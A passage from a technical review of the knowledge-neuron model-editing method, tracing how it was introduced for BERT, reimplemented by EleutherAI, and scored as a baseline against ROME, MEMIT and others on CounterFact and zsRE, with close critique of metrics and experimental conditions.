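# Damai Dai's knowledge neurons as a baseline in model-editing benchmarks and toolkits

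## The knowledge-neuron method and its first editing results, 2021

Model editing changes a trained language model's output about one chosen fact without retraining the model or disturbing its other output. A language model absorbs facts from its training text into its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some of those facts are wrong from the start, and others go out of date. Retraining a large model to correct one fact costs far more than the correction is worth, so around 2020 researchers began looking for local repairs.

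Dai, Dong and colleagues at Peking University and Microsoft Research proposed an early editing method in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). They argued that a handful of units inside the model, which they named knowledge neurons, express a given fact, and that rewriting the weights attached to those units can change it. Other researchers, including the team behind the 2022 editor ROME, later used the method as a baseline labelled KN, and it usually scored poorly. The original experiments were small and measured rather different things from later benchmarks.

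Those benchmarks judge an edit by three properties. An edit that changes the capital of Azerbaijan from Baku to Oslo has reliability if the model now completes "The capital of Azerbaijan is" with Oslo. It has generalization if the model also answers Oslo when the question is worded differently, and specificity, which many papers call locality, if the model still gives Dublin as Ireland's capital. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) formally defines an edit as an input x, the model's old output y, a desired output a, and a set X of inputs that mean the same as x. The edited model should return a for x and for the members of X, and keep its old outputs on unrelated inputs. The same paper traces the three measures to 2022 work by Mitchell and colleagues, so the first knowledge-neuron experiments predate them. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*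 (2026) still uses all three, but extends generalization to unseen complex tasks and calls progress on it "far from satisfactory".

### Feed-forward layers as keys and values

The method rests on a particular reading of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks. In each block an attention layer moves information between the words of the text, and a feed-forward layer then processes the vector at each word position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the feed-forward layers hold two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and proposed that they work like a lookup table. Leaving out constant terms, such a layer computes

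$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here x is the incoming vector, K and V are weight matrices, and f is a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each row k_i of K is a key. The product x · k_i measures how well the input matches that key, and f turns this match into the activation of neuron i. Each row v_i of V is a value, and the layer's output is the sum of the values, weighted by the activations. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this interpretation, with essentially the same formula.

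As evidence, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and asked graduate students to look at the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as fragments about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of words. In layers 1 to 10, the top word almost never matched the word that followed the key's strongest fragment. From layer 11 upward, the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

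Two other results in that paper are harder to reconcile with the idea that a few neurons hold a fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every value that went into it. A feed-forward layer can be a memory in Geva and colleagues' sense and still spread each fact over hundreds of entries, so Dai and colleagues needed a stronger hypothesis than Geva's.

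### Finding the neurons for one fact

Dai and colleagues worked with BERT-base-cased, a model trained to fill in missing words. It has 12 blocks with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, or 36,864 in all. They wrote each fact as a triplet of head entity, relation and tail entity, such as ⟨Azerbaijan, capital, Baku⟩. A query states the fact but leaves the tail blank, as in "The capital of Azerbaijan is ___", and BERT assigns a probability to every word that might fill the blank. They then looked for the neurons that the probability of "Baku" depends on.

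For this they borrowed integrated gradients, a technique that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to divide the credit for a network's output among its inputs, such as the pixels of an image. The gradient alone, which is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes, can be misleading. Their example is the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero and x gets no credit. Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the gradients along the path from a neutral baseline to the actual value.

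Dai and colleagues applied the idea to neurons. They let the activation of one neuron rise from 0 to its normal value w̄ and summed the gradients of the correct answer's probability P on the way:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar{w}}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar{w}\right)}{\partial w}, \qquad m = 20$$

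The expression on the right is the 20-step sum that replaces the integral in practice. The result is the neuron's attribution score.

The score measures how much probability the model loses when the neuron is set to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline. When only one neuron changes, that difference is P(w̄) − P(0). If BERT gives "Baku" a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.15, up to the error of the 20-step sum.

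For each query, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above 0.2 times the highest score. Many of these have little to do with the fact and may respond instead to the word "capital", say, or to the grammar of the sentence. The next step, refinement, removes them by comparing different wordings of the same fact, since neurons tied to the fact should score highly in all of them. The wordings came from ParaRel, a dataset in which experts had written an average of 8.63 templates for each of 38 relations. The team dropped relations with fewer than four templates, ran every wording of each remaining fact, and kept only the neurons that passed the threshold in a large enough share of the wordings. On average, 4.13 neurons per fact remained, about one in 9,000.

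These settings come from the revised paper, which Dai and colleagues published in May 2022 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. In the April 2021 preprint, they used a threshold of 0.3 times the maximum, required a neuron to pass in more than half of the wordings, and found 5.99 neurons per fact.

### Switching the neurons off and turning them up

To test whether the neurons mattered, the team set the neurons' activations to zero, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average. Doubling the activations raised it by 31.17%. The effects were larger in the preprint, which used larger sets of neurons, with a fall of 37.03% and a rise of 46.42%. In the preprint, the team also tested an unrelated fact each time, and the probability of its correct answer changed by less than half a percent in both experiments.

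Both changes are relative. A fall of 29.03% takes a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, at which "Baku" may well remain BERT's first choice. Most of the model's ability to give the answer therefore lies outside the selected neurons. The direction of the effect is expected, since the attribution score selects neurons whose removal lowers this probability. The small effect on unrelated facts is more informative because the selection did not guarantee it.

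The team also tested the neurons on sentences that had not been used to find them. For each fact, they collected sentences from the Bing search engine, some with both entities and some with only the head entity. In the preprint, the fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.451 on sentences with both entities, 0.020 on sentences with only the head, and −0.018 on random sentences. The contrast is clearer in individual sentences. "Baku is the capital and largest city of Azerbaijan" produced an average activation of 9.40, while a line about the time of sunrise in Baku, Azerbaijan, which names both entities but doesn't give the relation, produced only 0.54. This is the best evidence in the paper that the neurons track something close to the fact, but it only shows when they activate, which is not enough to establish that they can be used to edit the fact.

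### The editing rule

To change a fact, Dai and colleagues left the keys alone and rewrote the values. For each selected neuron i they applied

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - \lambda_1 t + \lambda_2 t', \qquad \lambda_1 = 1,\; \lambda_2 = 8$$

where t is the embedding of the old answer (the vector by which the model represents that word) and t′ the embedding of the new one.

In the Azerbaijan example, the preprint lists four neurons, one in layer 8, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10. To move the capital to Oslo, the rule subtracts the embedding of "Baku" from each of the four value vectors and adds eight times the embedding of "Oslo". The query about Azerbaijan's capital still matches the keys and activates the neurons as before, but each neuron now adds an extra w̄(8t′ − t) to its layer's output, which pushes the output away from "Baku" and much more strongly toward "Oslo". The rule requires no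 training, but it assumes that a value vector in the middle of the network uses roughly the same coordinates as the word embeddings. Geva and colleagues had called this assumption naïve when they made it themselves, and it held up badly in the lower layers of their model.

The push also occurs whenever another query activates one of these neurons. A neuron that responds to every question about capitals would push all the answers toward Oslo. Dai and colleagues therefore edited only neurons shared by fewer than 10% of the facts with the same relation.

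That filter does not cover facts with other relations, though the paper's own examples suggest it may have needed to. Neuron 1122 in layer 10 is on the preprint's lists for both Baku as the capital of Azerbaijan and Vienna as the birthplace of the composer Kurt Schwertsik. It may have something to do with cities in general. Whatever its role, using this neuron to edit Azerbaijan's capital would also nudge the model's answer for Schwertsik's birthplace toward Oslo.

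### Results of the first edits

The team drew ten facts that BERT already knew from each relation, roughly 340 in all, and chose a random new answer of the same type for each, a city for a city. They edited about four neurons per fact and repeated the procedure with equally many random neurons. Side effects they measured by perplexity, which is higher the less probability a model gives to the right words. The revised text of *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* gives these results:

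| | Knowledge neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Old answer replaced by any other | 48.5% | 4.7% |
| New answer becomes the top prediction | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Rise in perplexity, same relation | 8.4 | 10.1 |
| Rise in perplexity, other relations | 7.2 | 4.3 |

The 34.4% success rate would now be called a reliability score. About two in three edits failed, and 14.1% of edits replaced the old answer with a word other than the intended one. Dai and colleagues called the success rate "nontrivial", which is fair compared with 0.0%, and expected that editing more neurons would raise it.

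The perplexity figures measure specificity only roughly. Dai and colleagues interpreted them as showing little harm to other knowledge. Compared with editing random neurons, though, the edits did slightly less damage within the relation and more damage outside it. A filter that checks only facts of the same relation would be expected to produce this pattern, but the differences are too small to support strong conclusions. In the same paper, perplexity before editing ranged from 28 for one relation to 2,279 for another, so a few relations could dominate an average rise of 7 or 8 points.

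The team had used many wordings to find the neurons, but none of the four measures in the table records whether a new answer generalizes to a wording the method had not already seen. Later benchmarks would test this.

A companion study tested erasing whole relations that often carry personal information (place of birth, citizenship, occupation and place of work). For each relation, it set to zero the value vectors of the 20 neurons that recurred most often across the relation's facts. Perplexity rose by 36.7% to 141.2% on the erased relation and by 1.1% to 10.1% on other relations.

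### What the authors claimed, and an early objection

Dai and colleagues presented both editing studies as "a proof of concept" and left precise fact editing for future work. They acknowledged that they had tested only fill-in-the-blank queries with single-word answers and had hardly looked at how knowledge neurons interact. They also made their abstract more cautious between preprint and publication, changing "highly correlated" to "positively correlated" when describing the link between neuron activation and the expression of facts, and referring to "preliminary studies". They were confident from the start that the method would carry over easily to other pretrained models, though they had tried only BERT. An open-source replication by the research group EleutherAI, *knowledge neurons*, extended the technique to models that write text from left to right.

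Within a month of the preprint's release, Hubinger discussed it in an AI Alignment Forum post also titled *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. He called it probably the most exciting machine-learning paper he had read that year and described its editing rule as "pretty mind-blowing". A sceptical commenter replied that adding the new answer's embedding and subtracting the old one's should favour the new answer at any active neuron, whether or not that neuron stores the fact, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the method has found where the fact is stored. The commenter added that the preprint gave only three chosen examples of updating, with no success rate and no comparison with other neurons. Hubinger then added a note to the post calling the sceptical view quite reasonable.

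The revised paper reported both the success rate and a comparison with random neurons, which answers part of the complaint. But a random neuron is probably much less active on the query than one chosen for its influence there, and changing the value vector of a weakly active neuron has little effect on the output. The 0.0% success rate for random neurons shows that an edit needs neurons that matter for the query, but not that those neurons must hold the fact. Testing that would require editing equally active neurons with low attribution scores, which the updating experiment did not do.

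## The EleutherAI code and the CounterFact test, 2021 to 2022

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested KN on a far larger scale than the original paper did, using thousands of facts and comparing it with several other editors, including their own, ROME. They ran EleutherAI's reimplementation, *knowledge neurons*, rather than Dai and colleagues' own program. Later toolkits also adopted the reimplementation, so a KN score depends in part on choices that EleutherAI made. The repository dates from July 2021, three months after Dai and colleagues' preprint, and its last recorded change dates from February 2022, three months before their revised paper came out.

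### The replication on BERT

EleutherAI first looked for the neurons of every fact in ParaRel, using the uncased version of BERT-base, which ignores capital letters. The repository's author then repeated the preprint's two activation experiments, switching each fact's neurons off in one and turning them up in the other, and got results that looked broadly similar.

The one difference was that switching off a fact's neurons disturbed unrelated facts slightly more than in the original. The author suspected that the choice of unrelated facts caused this. Dai and colleagues had probably taken them from other relations, whereas the replication only required a different ParaRel identifier, and two entries with different identifiers can express the same fact. If that is right, some of the replication's "unrelated" facts were in fact related, and the discrepancy is only weak evidence about the method.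 The author planned to rerun the experiment.

The published replication covers only activations. It supports the claim that these neurons influence BERT's answer, but it did not measure how often rewriting their values makes BERT give a chosen answer instead.

### From BERT to GPT

The extension to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo mattered more for later benchmarks. In BERT, the code measures neurons at the position of the blank to be filled. GPT models generate text from left to right and have no blank, so the code measures their neurons at the last position of the prompt, and the answer has to come immediately afterwards.

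Answers of several tokens needed a further change. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and a GPT model may need three tokens for one name. *knowledge neurons* computes the integrated gradients once for each token in the answer and takes the mean. A neuron that contributes 0.15 to the first token of a three-token name and nothing to the other two therefore gets a score of 0.05. For BERT, the answer must still be a single token. The documentation explains the averaging for attribution but not for editing, where the rule requires one embedding for the new answer but a three-token name has three.

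The supported models were the smallest GPT-2 and three sizes of GPT-Neo, from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. EleutherAI documented results only for BERT. Its to-do list still includes finding a good dataset for GPT-like models, because ParaRel's sentences do not always end with the answer.

### Settings and editing operation

EleutherAI's worked example uses the preprint's values, keeping a neuron if it scores above 0.3 times the maximum in at least about half of the wordings. In the revised version of *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai and colleagues adjusted the required share of wordings for each relation, starting at 0.7 and moving it by 0.05 at a time until the facts had between two and five neurons on average. Unlike fixed thresholds, this procedure controls the size of the edit when the relation changes, and it could do the same when the model changes.

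The example also passes the refined neurons straight to the editing function, skipping the safeguard of first discarding those that many facts of the same relation share. In the original experiments, two facts with the same relation had an average of 1.23 neurons in common, out of about four per fact, so sharing was common enough for the filter to matter. EleutherAI's to-do list includes the related idea of adding negative examples that express a different fact in the same way.

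It is less clear how the editing operation compares with the original. Dai and colleagues' rule adjusts the existing value vectors, whereas a comment in EleutherAI's example describes the edit as replacing the weights with the embedding of the new answer. If the comment is literally accurate, the edit would erase the neuron's previous contribution and give the new answer a weight of one instead of eight. Meng and colleagues describe KN as adding scaled embedding vectors to the weights, which is closer to the original, but they don't give the scale. A factor smaller than eight would push the model less strongly toward the new answer and could by itself cause edits to fail.

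### zsRE and CounterFact

Meng and colleagues tested editors on two datasets. The older one, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions and answers. One sample record gives 1958 as the year the Swiss army commissioned the Panzer 58 tank. The record also includes a reworded question to test generalization and, to test specificity, an unrelated question about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off (an Australian strike). An answer counts as correct only if it is the model's top prediction.

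All the facts in zsRE are true, so a model may answer some of the questions correctly without being edited. GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, answered 22.2% of the questions correctly before any editing. The unrelated questions were also an insensitive test of specificity. Across seven editors, specificity ranged from 23.2% to 24.9%, against 24.2% for the unedited model. An edit is most likely to unintentionally affect similar subjects, and a randomly chosen question rarely concerns one.

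The team built CounterFact to make the test harder. It contains 21,919 records derived from ParaRel, each with a false fact to write into the model. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The facts are false because earlier benchmarks often used changes that were already likely under the model, which made editing look easier than it is. Each record has one prompt for the edit and two paraphrases, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in". Ten neighbourhood prompts cover other subjects that share the old answer, such as the airline AnadoluJet, whose headquarters should stay in Ankara. The prompts stop where the answer begins, as a GPT model requires, so CounterFact is close to the dataset EleutherAI was looking for.

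### How CounterFact scores an edit

CounterFact compares only two probabilities, that of the new answer and that of the old one. Efficacy is the share of records in which the new answer is more probable than the old one after the edit. The paraphrase score applies the same test to the reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score reverses it and counts the prompts about similar subjects on which the old answer is still more probable. The overall score S is the harmonic mean of the three:

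$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{ES} + \frac{1}{PS} + \frac{1}{NS}}$$

where ES, PS and NS stand for efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood.

This is a lenient test. If the edited model gives Glasgow a probability of 2% and Ankara 1%, the edit passes, even if the model's top prediction is Istanbul. Dai and colleagues had counted an update as successful only if the new answer became the top prediction. The unedited model also scores well above zero, because it sometimes assigns the false answer a higher probability than the true one.

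A separate fluency score measures how varied the model's generated text is, using the entropy of its two-word and three-word sequences. The score falls when the text becomes repetitive.

### KN's result on GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues ran the comparison on 7,500 CounterFact records. Besides KN and ROME, they tested plain fine-tuning of one layer and fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight may move. They also tested MEND, which uses a second network trained beforehand to turn the gradient for a new fact into a weight change.

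| | Overall | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-2 XL | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 626.6 |
| KN | 35.6 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 570.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 607.1 |
| Limited fine-tuning | 66.9 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 621.4 |
| MEND | 57.9 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 624.2 |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 621.9 |

KN's overall score works out as

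$$S_{\mathrm{KN}} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{28.7} + \frac{1}{28.0} + \frac{1}{72.9}} \approx 35.6$$

The ordinary average of the same three numbers would be 43.2. A harmonic mean stays close to its smallest terms, here efficacy and paraphrase. Even a perfect neighbourhood score of 100 would have raised KN's overall score only to 37.2.

The efficacy figure means that most KN edits failed. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer a higher probability than the new one in 77.8% of the records. KN reduced that share by 6.5 points, a net change in about one in twelve of those records. The average gap between the two probabilities also changed little. The new answer was 4.8 percentage points less probable than the true one before editing and 3.4 points less probable afterwards. With ROME, it was 97.9 points more probable.

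KN's neighbourhood score of 72.9 is not a sign of precision, even though it is only 2.5 points below ROME's. An unedited model scores 78.1. KN lost 5.2 points from that level while writing few facts, compared with a loss of 2.7 for ROME, which wrote nearly all of them.

Fluency also dropped by 56 points, far more than under ROME or either kind of fine-tuning. The code was therefore changing the model's behaviour, though mostly not towards the intended answer, so the low efficacy can't be explained by edits too weak to have any effect.

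"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that KN is "unable to make effective edits" and marks it as failing on both generalization and specificity. The claim that KN's edits are ineffective is well supported. The generalization failure is harder to judge from these numbers, because a method has to write a fact before anyone can test whether it carries over to other wordings. KN raised the paraphrase score by 3.3 points, about half its gain in efficacy, and differences this small show little about how a successful KN edit would generalize.

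A version of MEND trained on CounterFact itself scored lower overall than KN. It wrote 100.0% of the facts and carried them over to 97.0% of the paraphrases, but it also changed most of the neighbours. Its neighbourhood score of 5.5 reduced its total to 14.9, below the unedited model's 30.5.

### How ROME finds and writes a fact

Like KN, ROME is a locate-then-edit method that changes the value side of a feed-forward layer, but the two differ in where they search for a fact and what they write to the layer.

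To find which internal states matter for recalling a fact, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose correct continuation is "Seattle". On the first run they record all the internal states. On the second they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which obscures the subject and lowers the probability of "Seattle". On the third they keep the noise but restore one state to its recorded value. If the probability recovers, that state carries information needed for the answer.

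Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The team then restored the outputs of feed-forward and attention layers separately, ten layers at a time. At that token, restoring the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6. They inferred that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve properties of the subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

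KN scores neurons at the position where the model predicts the answer, rather than at the subject, and in BERT most of the neurons it found were in the topmost layers. Meng and colleagues also found that states near the output of GPT-2 XL strongly influence it, but this is expected and doesn't show that the fact is stored there. When they applied ROME's edits at different tokens and layers, the edits worked best in middle layers at the last token of the subject. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalized poorly, changed other facts, or both.

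The second step writes the fact. In Geva and colleagues' picture, each neuron has its own key and its own value. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix of the feed-forward layer, W, as one memory in which the key is the whole pattern of neuron activations. A key k* stands for the subject, and they compute it by averaging the activations at the end of the subject's name after various random prefixes. A value v* stands for the new property. They find it by optimization, looking for an output vector that makes the model predict the new answer while its continuation of "[subject] is a" changes as little as possible. The new matrix must return v* for k* and otherwise disturb the stored associations as little as it can. The solution is

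$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where C records which activations tend to occur together, estimated from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives exactly v*. For any other pattern k, the output shifts by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which is small unless k resembles k* in ways that are unusual for ordinary text.

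With KN, by contrast, the shift depends only on the few selected neurons, even when the rest of the activation pattern has little in common with the edited fact. KN also uses a fixed multiple of the word embedding without checking whether the result produces the intended answer, whereas ROME optimizes v* until it does. The gap in efficacy may be due as much to how the methods write the new fact as to how they choose where to write it, and the CounterFact comparison doesn't separate the two.

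Meng and colleagues compared causal tracing and integrated gradients directly, but only on a few example facts. They applied both methods to the same prompts and drew the results as heatmaps. The integrated-gradient heatmaps were scattered and showed neither the importance of the subject's last token nor the role of the middle feed-forward layers. This is evidence against using integrated gradients to map where a model recalls a fact. It is weaker evidence against the neurons that KN selects, because the team scored whole state vectors at every position, while KN scores single neurons at one position and then compares several wordings.

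### The conditions of the comparison

KN had the least favourable conditions of the editors tested. Meng and colleagues searched for the best layer for both kinds of fine-tuning, and also for the best limit for the limited kind. They trained additional versions of MEND and of KE, a similar editor, on data from the benchmarks. For KN, they used EleutherAI's default settings, which came from work on BERT, on a 48-layer model that EleutherAI didn't list as supported. They don't say in their description of the KN baseline how many wordings of each fact they gave the refinement step. Each CounterFact record has one prompt for the edit and two paraphrases reserved for testing, and the refinement step has nothing to compare if it receives only the one prompt.

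Better settings might have raised KN's score, though probably not close to ROME's, because its edits moved the probabilities so little. The paper doesn't test this. It also reports no KN results on any other model. Its second CounterFact test, which used 2,000 records on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, covers only ROME, MEND and the two kinds of fine-tuning. The zsRE table leaves out KN too. The 2022 evidence that KN fails therefore comes from one model and one dataset.

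The team released its evaluation code as *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)* (2022), which includes a single script that runs any of the baselines on CounterFact. To add a new editor, a researcher only has to supply a settings file and a function that returns the edited model.

### MEMIT and ten thousand edits

ROME writes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with a new editor, MEMIT. MEMIT computes a target vector for every fact, then divides the necessary change among several feed-forward layers, six in GPT-J. Within each layer, it solves for all the facts at once. ROME requires the edited matrix to return v* exactly, while MEMIT keeps the total error small over both old and new associations.

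The team wrote 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J with each method:

| | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| ROME, one fact after another | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

ROME was nearly perfect on single edits but ended up below the unedited model on all three measures. On CounterFact, its results held up through about ten edits and had begun to deteriorate by 32. MEND's results on CounterFact show the same pattern as KN's neighbourhood score. After 10,000 edits, MEND had a neighbourhood score of 83.0, against 83.5 for the unedited GPT-J, which Meng and colleagues attribute to MEND leaving the model nearly unchanged. Its efficacy was 15.7, half a point above the unedited model's.

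These tests did not include KN. The paper mentions Dai and colleagues' work only among earlier methods that alter sparse sets of neurons, before adopting the view that a whole layer acts as one memory. The paper says another editor, SERAC, was left out because its code was not yet public, but gives no reason for leaving out KN.

KN would probably have done badly at 10,000 edits. At about four neurons per fact, that many edits to BERT-base would mean some 40,000 changes to its 36,864 value vectors, and facts of the same relation would keep rewriting the same ones. GPT-J has more value vectors, but the overlap within relations would probably remain. KN would also have been slow. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds to find the neurons for one fact in BERT, a far smaller model than GPT-J, and at that rate 10,000 facts would take about 37 hours. These are inferences from the method's design,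 because Meng and colleagues did not test KN at this scale in 2022. KN's results on single edits are a poor guide, since ROME was near-perfect on single edits and still collapsed at this scale.

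## The Yao et al. survey and the EasyEdit toolkit, 2023 to 2024

By 2023 there were many model-editing methods, and their inventors had tested them on different models under different conditions. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, compared nine of these methods and a fine-tuning baseline in one set of experiments. KN, ROME and MEMIT represented the locate-then-edit family. The others included KE, MEND and IKE. IKE puts the new fact into the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

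The team, mostly at Zhejiang University, used zsRE and CounterFact to test edits to two models. T5-XL has 3 billion parameters, with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and only a decoder. For each test, the researchers edited one fact, scored the edited model, and restored the original weights before the next edit.

### The top-prediction metric

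Yao and colleagues count an edit as reliable only if the new answer becomes the model's top prediction:

$$\mathrm{Reliability} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_y f_{\theta_e}(y \mid x_e) = y_e\}\right]$$

Here x_e is the edited prompt, y_e the new answer and f_θe the edited model. Generalization applies the same formula to reworded prompts. Specificity is the share of unrelated prompts on which the edited model's output matches the original model's, whether or not that output is correct.

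The survey's CounterFact scores aren't directly comparable with those in the ROME paper, although the team describes its model and dataset settings as the same. In the ROME paper, an edit only has to make the new answer more probable than the old one, which is already true for unedited GPT-2 XL in 22.2% of cases. Under the survey's rule, an unedited model should score close to zero on false facts. KN's efficacy of 28.7 in the ROME paper and its reliability of 1.66 in the survey therefore have different starting points, and they also come from different models.

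The specificity scores differ just as much. Suppose an edit that places Gazi University in Glasgow also changes the model's answer for the airline AnadoluJet from Ankara to Istanbul. The survey counts this as damage, but the ROME paper's test does not as long as Ankara remains more probable than Glasgow. An unedited model scores 78.1 on the ROME paper's neighbourhood prompts and, by definition, 100 on the survey's specificity measure.

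The change of metric matters less for strong editors such as ROME, which makes the new answer almost certain and so passes either test. KN mostly changes probabilities by a small amount, which can be enough to pass the lenient test but far too little to pass the strict one.

### KN's scores on T5-XL and GPT-J

Yao and colleagues report these percentages for the three locate-then-edit methods:

| Dataset | Model | Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Specificity |
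|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | T5-XL | KN | 22.51 | 22.70 | 16.43 |
| zsRE | GPT-J | KN | 11.34 | 9.40 | 90.03 |
| zsRE | GPT-J | ROME | 99.18 | 94.90 | 99.19 |
| zsRE | GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.23 | 87.16 | 99.62 |
| CounterFact | T5-XL | KN | 47.86 | 46.78 | 57.10 |
| CounterFact | GPT-J | KN | 1.66 | 1.38 | 58.28 |
| CounterFact | GPT-J | ROME | 99.80 | 86.63 | 93.61 |
| CounterFact | GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.90 | 73.13 | 97.17 |

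ROME and MEMIT have no rows for T5-XL because the team found that they work only on decoder-only models such as GPT-J.

In every KN row, generalization is within two points of reliability, whereas on CounterFact, rewording the prompt lowers ROME's score by 13 points and MEMIT's by 27. As in the ROME paper, KN mostly fails to make the edit in the first place. On GPT-J, KN's generalization score is about 83% of its reliability on both datasets, a proportion between MEMIT's and ROME's on CounterFact. But KN succeeds in only about one in sixty edits on CounterFact, so this is weak evidence that its successful edits generalize well.

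The close match on T5-XL may have arisen because KN's edits pushed the model toward the new answer whatever the question. Such an edit would also produce the new answer when the question is reworded, which would raise the generalization score. KN changed about five in six of the answers to unrelated zsRE questions, but the specificity score measures only whether an answer changed, so the published figures can't show how many changed to the new answer.

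An editor that did nothing would score 100 on this zsRE test, so KN's much higher score of 90.03 with GPT-J doesn't show that it edits well. KE scored 94.18 on the same test while writing only 6.60% of the facts. On CounterFact's harder specificity test, KN changed about 42% of GPT-J's answers, compared with 6% for ROME, even though KN wrote almost none of the intended facts.

KN's best result was on T5-XL with CounterFact, where it successfully edited nearly half the facts and placed fifth of the eight methods that could edit the model. Its edits probably produced most of that score. On the same test, KE left 96% of the unrelated answers intact and scored 1.00 out of 100 for reliability, so an unedited T5-XL is unlikely to score much higher than KE did.

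### The verdict on larger models

Yao and colleagues conclude that KN, KE and CaliNet (which adds neurons to the model) perform acceptably on smaller models and poorly on larger ones. They tested no small models themselves, but they mention that earlier studies had mostly edited models with under 1 billion parameters, such as BERT. Their conclusion about smaller models therefore probably rests on those studies, which used different tests.

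In the survey, KN scored lower on GPT-J than on T5-XL, but the two models differ in more than size. T5-XL has an encoder, and the team used a version fine-tuned on Natural Questions, the dataset that supplied the unrelated zsRE questions, but left GPT-J in its original state. EleutherAI's KN code also did not list T5 as a supported model, so the T5-XL runs needed an adapted version. KE and CaliNet, which received the same verdict as KN, were both more reliable on GPT-J than on T5-XL in both datasets.

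The ROME paper's result is another reason to doubt that size is the cause. The paper's efficacy test requires only that the new answer be more probable than the old one, which is always true when the new answer is the top prediction. KN's 47.86 on T5-XL therefore implies a score of roughly 48 or more on that test. On GPT-2 XL, which has half as many parameters, KN scored only 28.7. Architecture, or the way the code handles each architecture, would explain this better than scale, though the fine-tuning of T5-XL may also have played a part.

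ROME wrote 36.85% of the CounterFact facts into OPT-13B but 99.80% into the larger GPT-NeoX-20B. ROME has to invert a matrix, and Yao and colleagues found that this matrix has no inverse in OPT-13B. Comparing only GPT-J with OPT-13B could therefore give the false impression that ROME fails on large models.

Because of limited computing resources, the team ran only IKE, ROME and MEMIT on these two models. They also left KN out of the remaining performance tests, which covered batch editing, sequential editing, portability (whether the model can use the new fact in related questions) and specificity in more detail. KN was excluded from batch editing because it cannot write several facts at once. For sequential editing, where each edit stays in place while the next is made, the team chose only editors with strong results on single facts. Apart from running times, the survey's only evidence on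 KN is the four rows above.

To find out whether KN gets worse with scale, someone would have to run it on several sizes of one model family with the same code and metric. EleutherAI's code already supported three sizes of GPT-Neo, but the survey included none of them.

### KN on LLaMA-2

The same Zhejiang University group turned its experimental code into a public toolkit, *EasyEdit*. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented it as a common framework for a field in which every editor had its own program and input format. A user supplies prompts and new answers and chooses an editor and a settings file. A single function then applies the edit, and an evaluation module scores the model.

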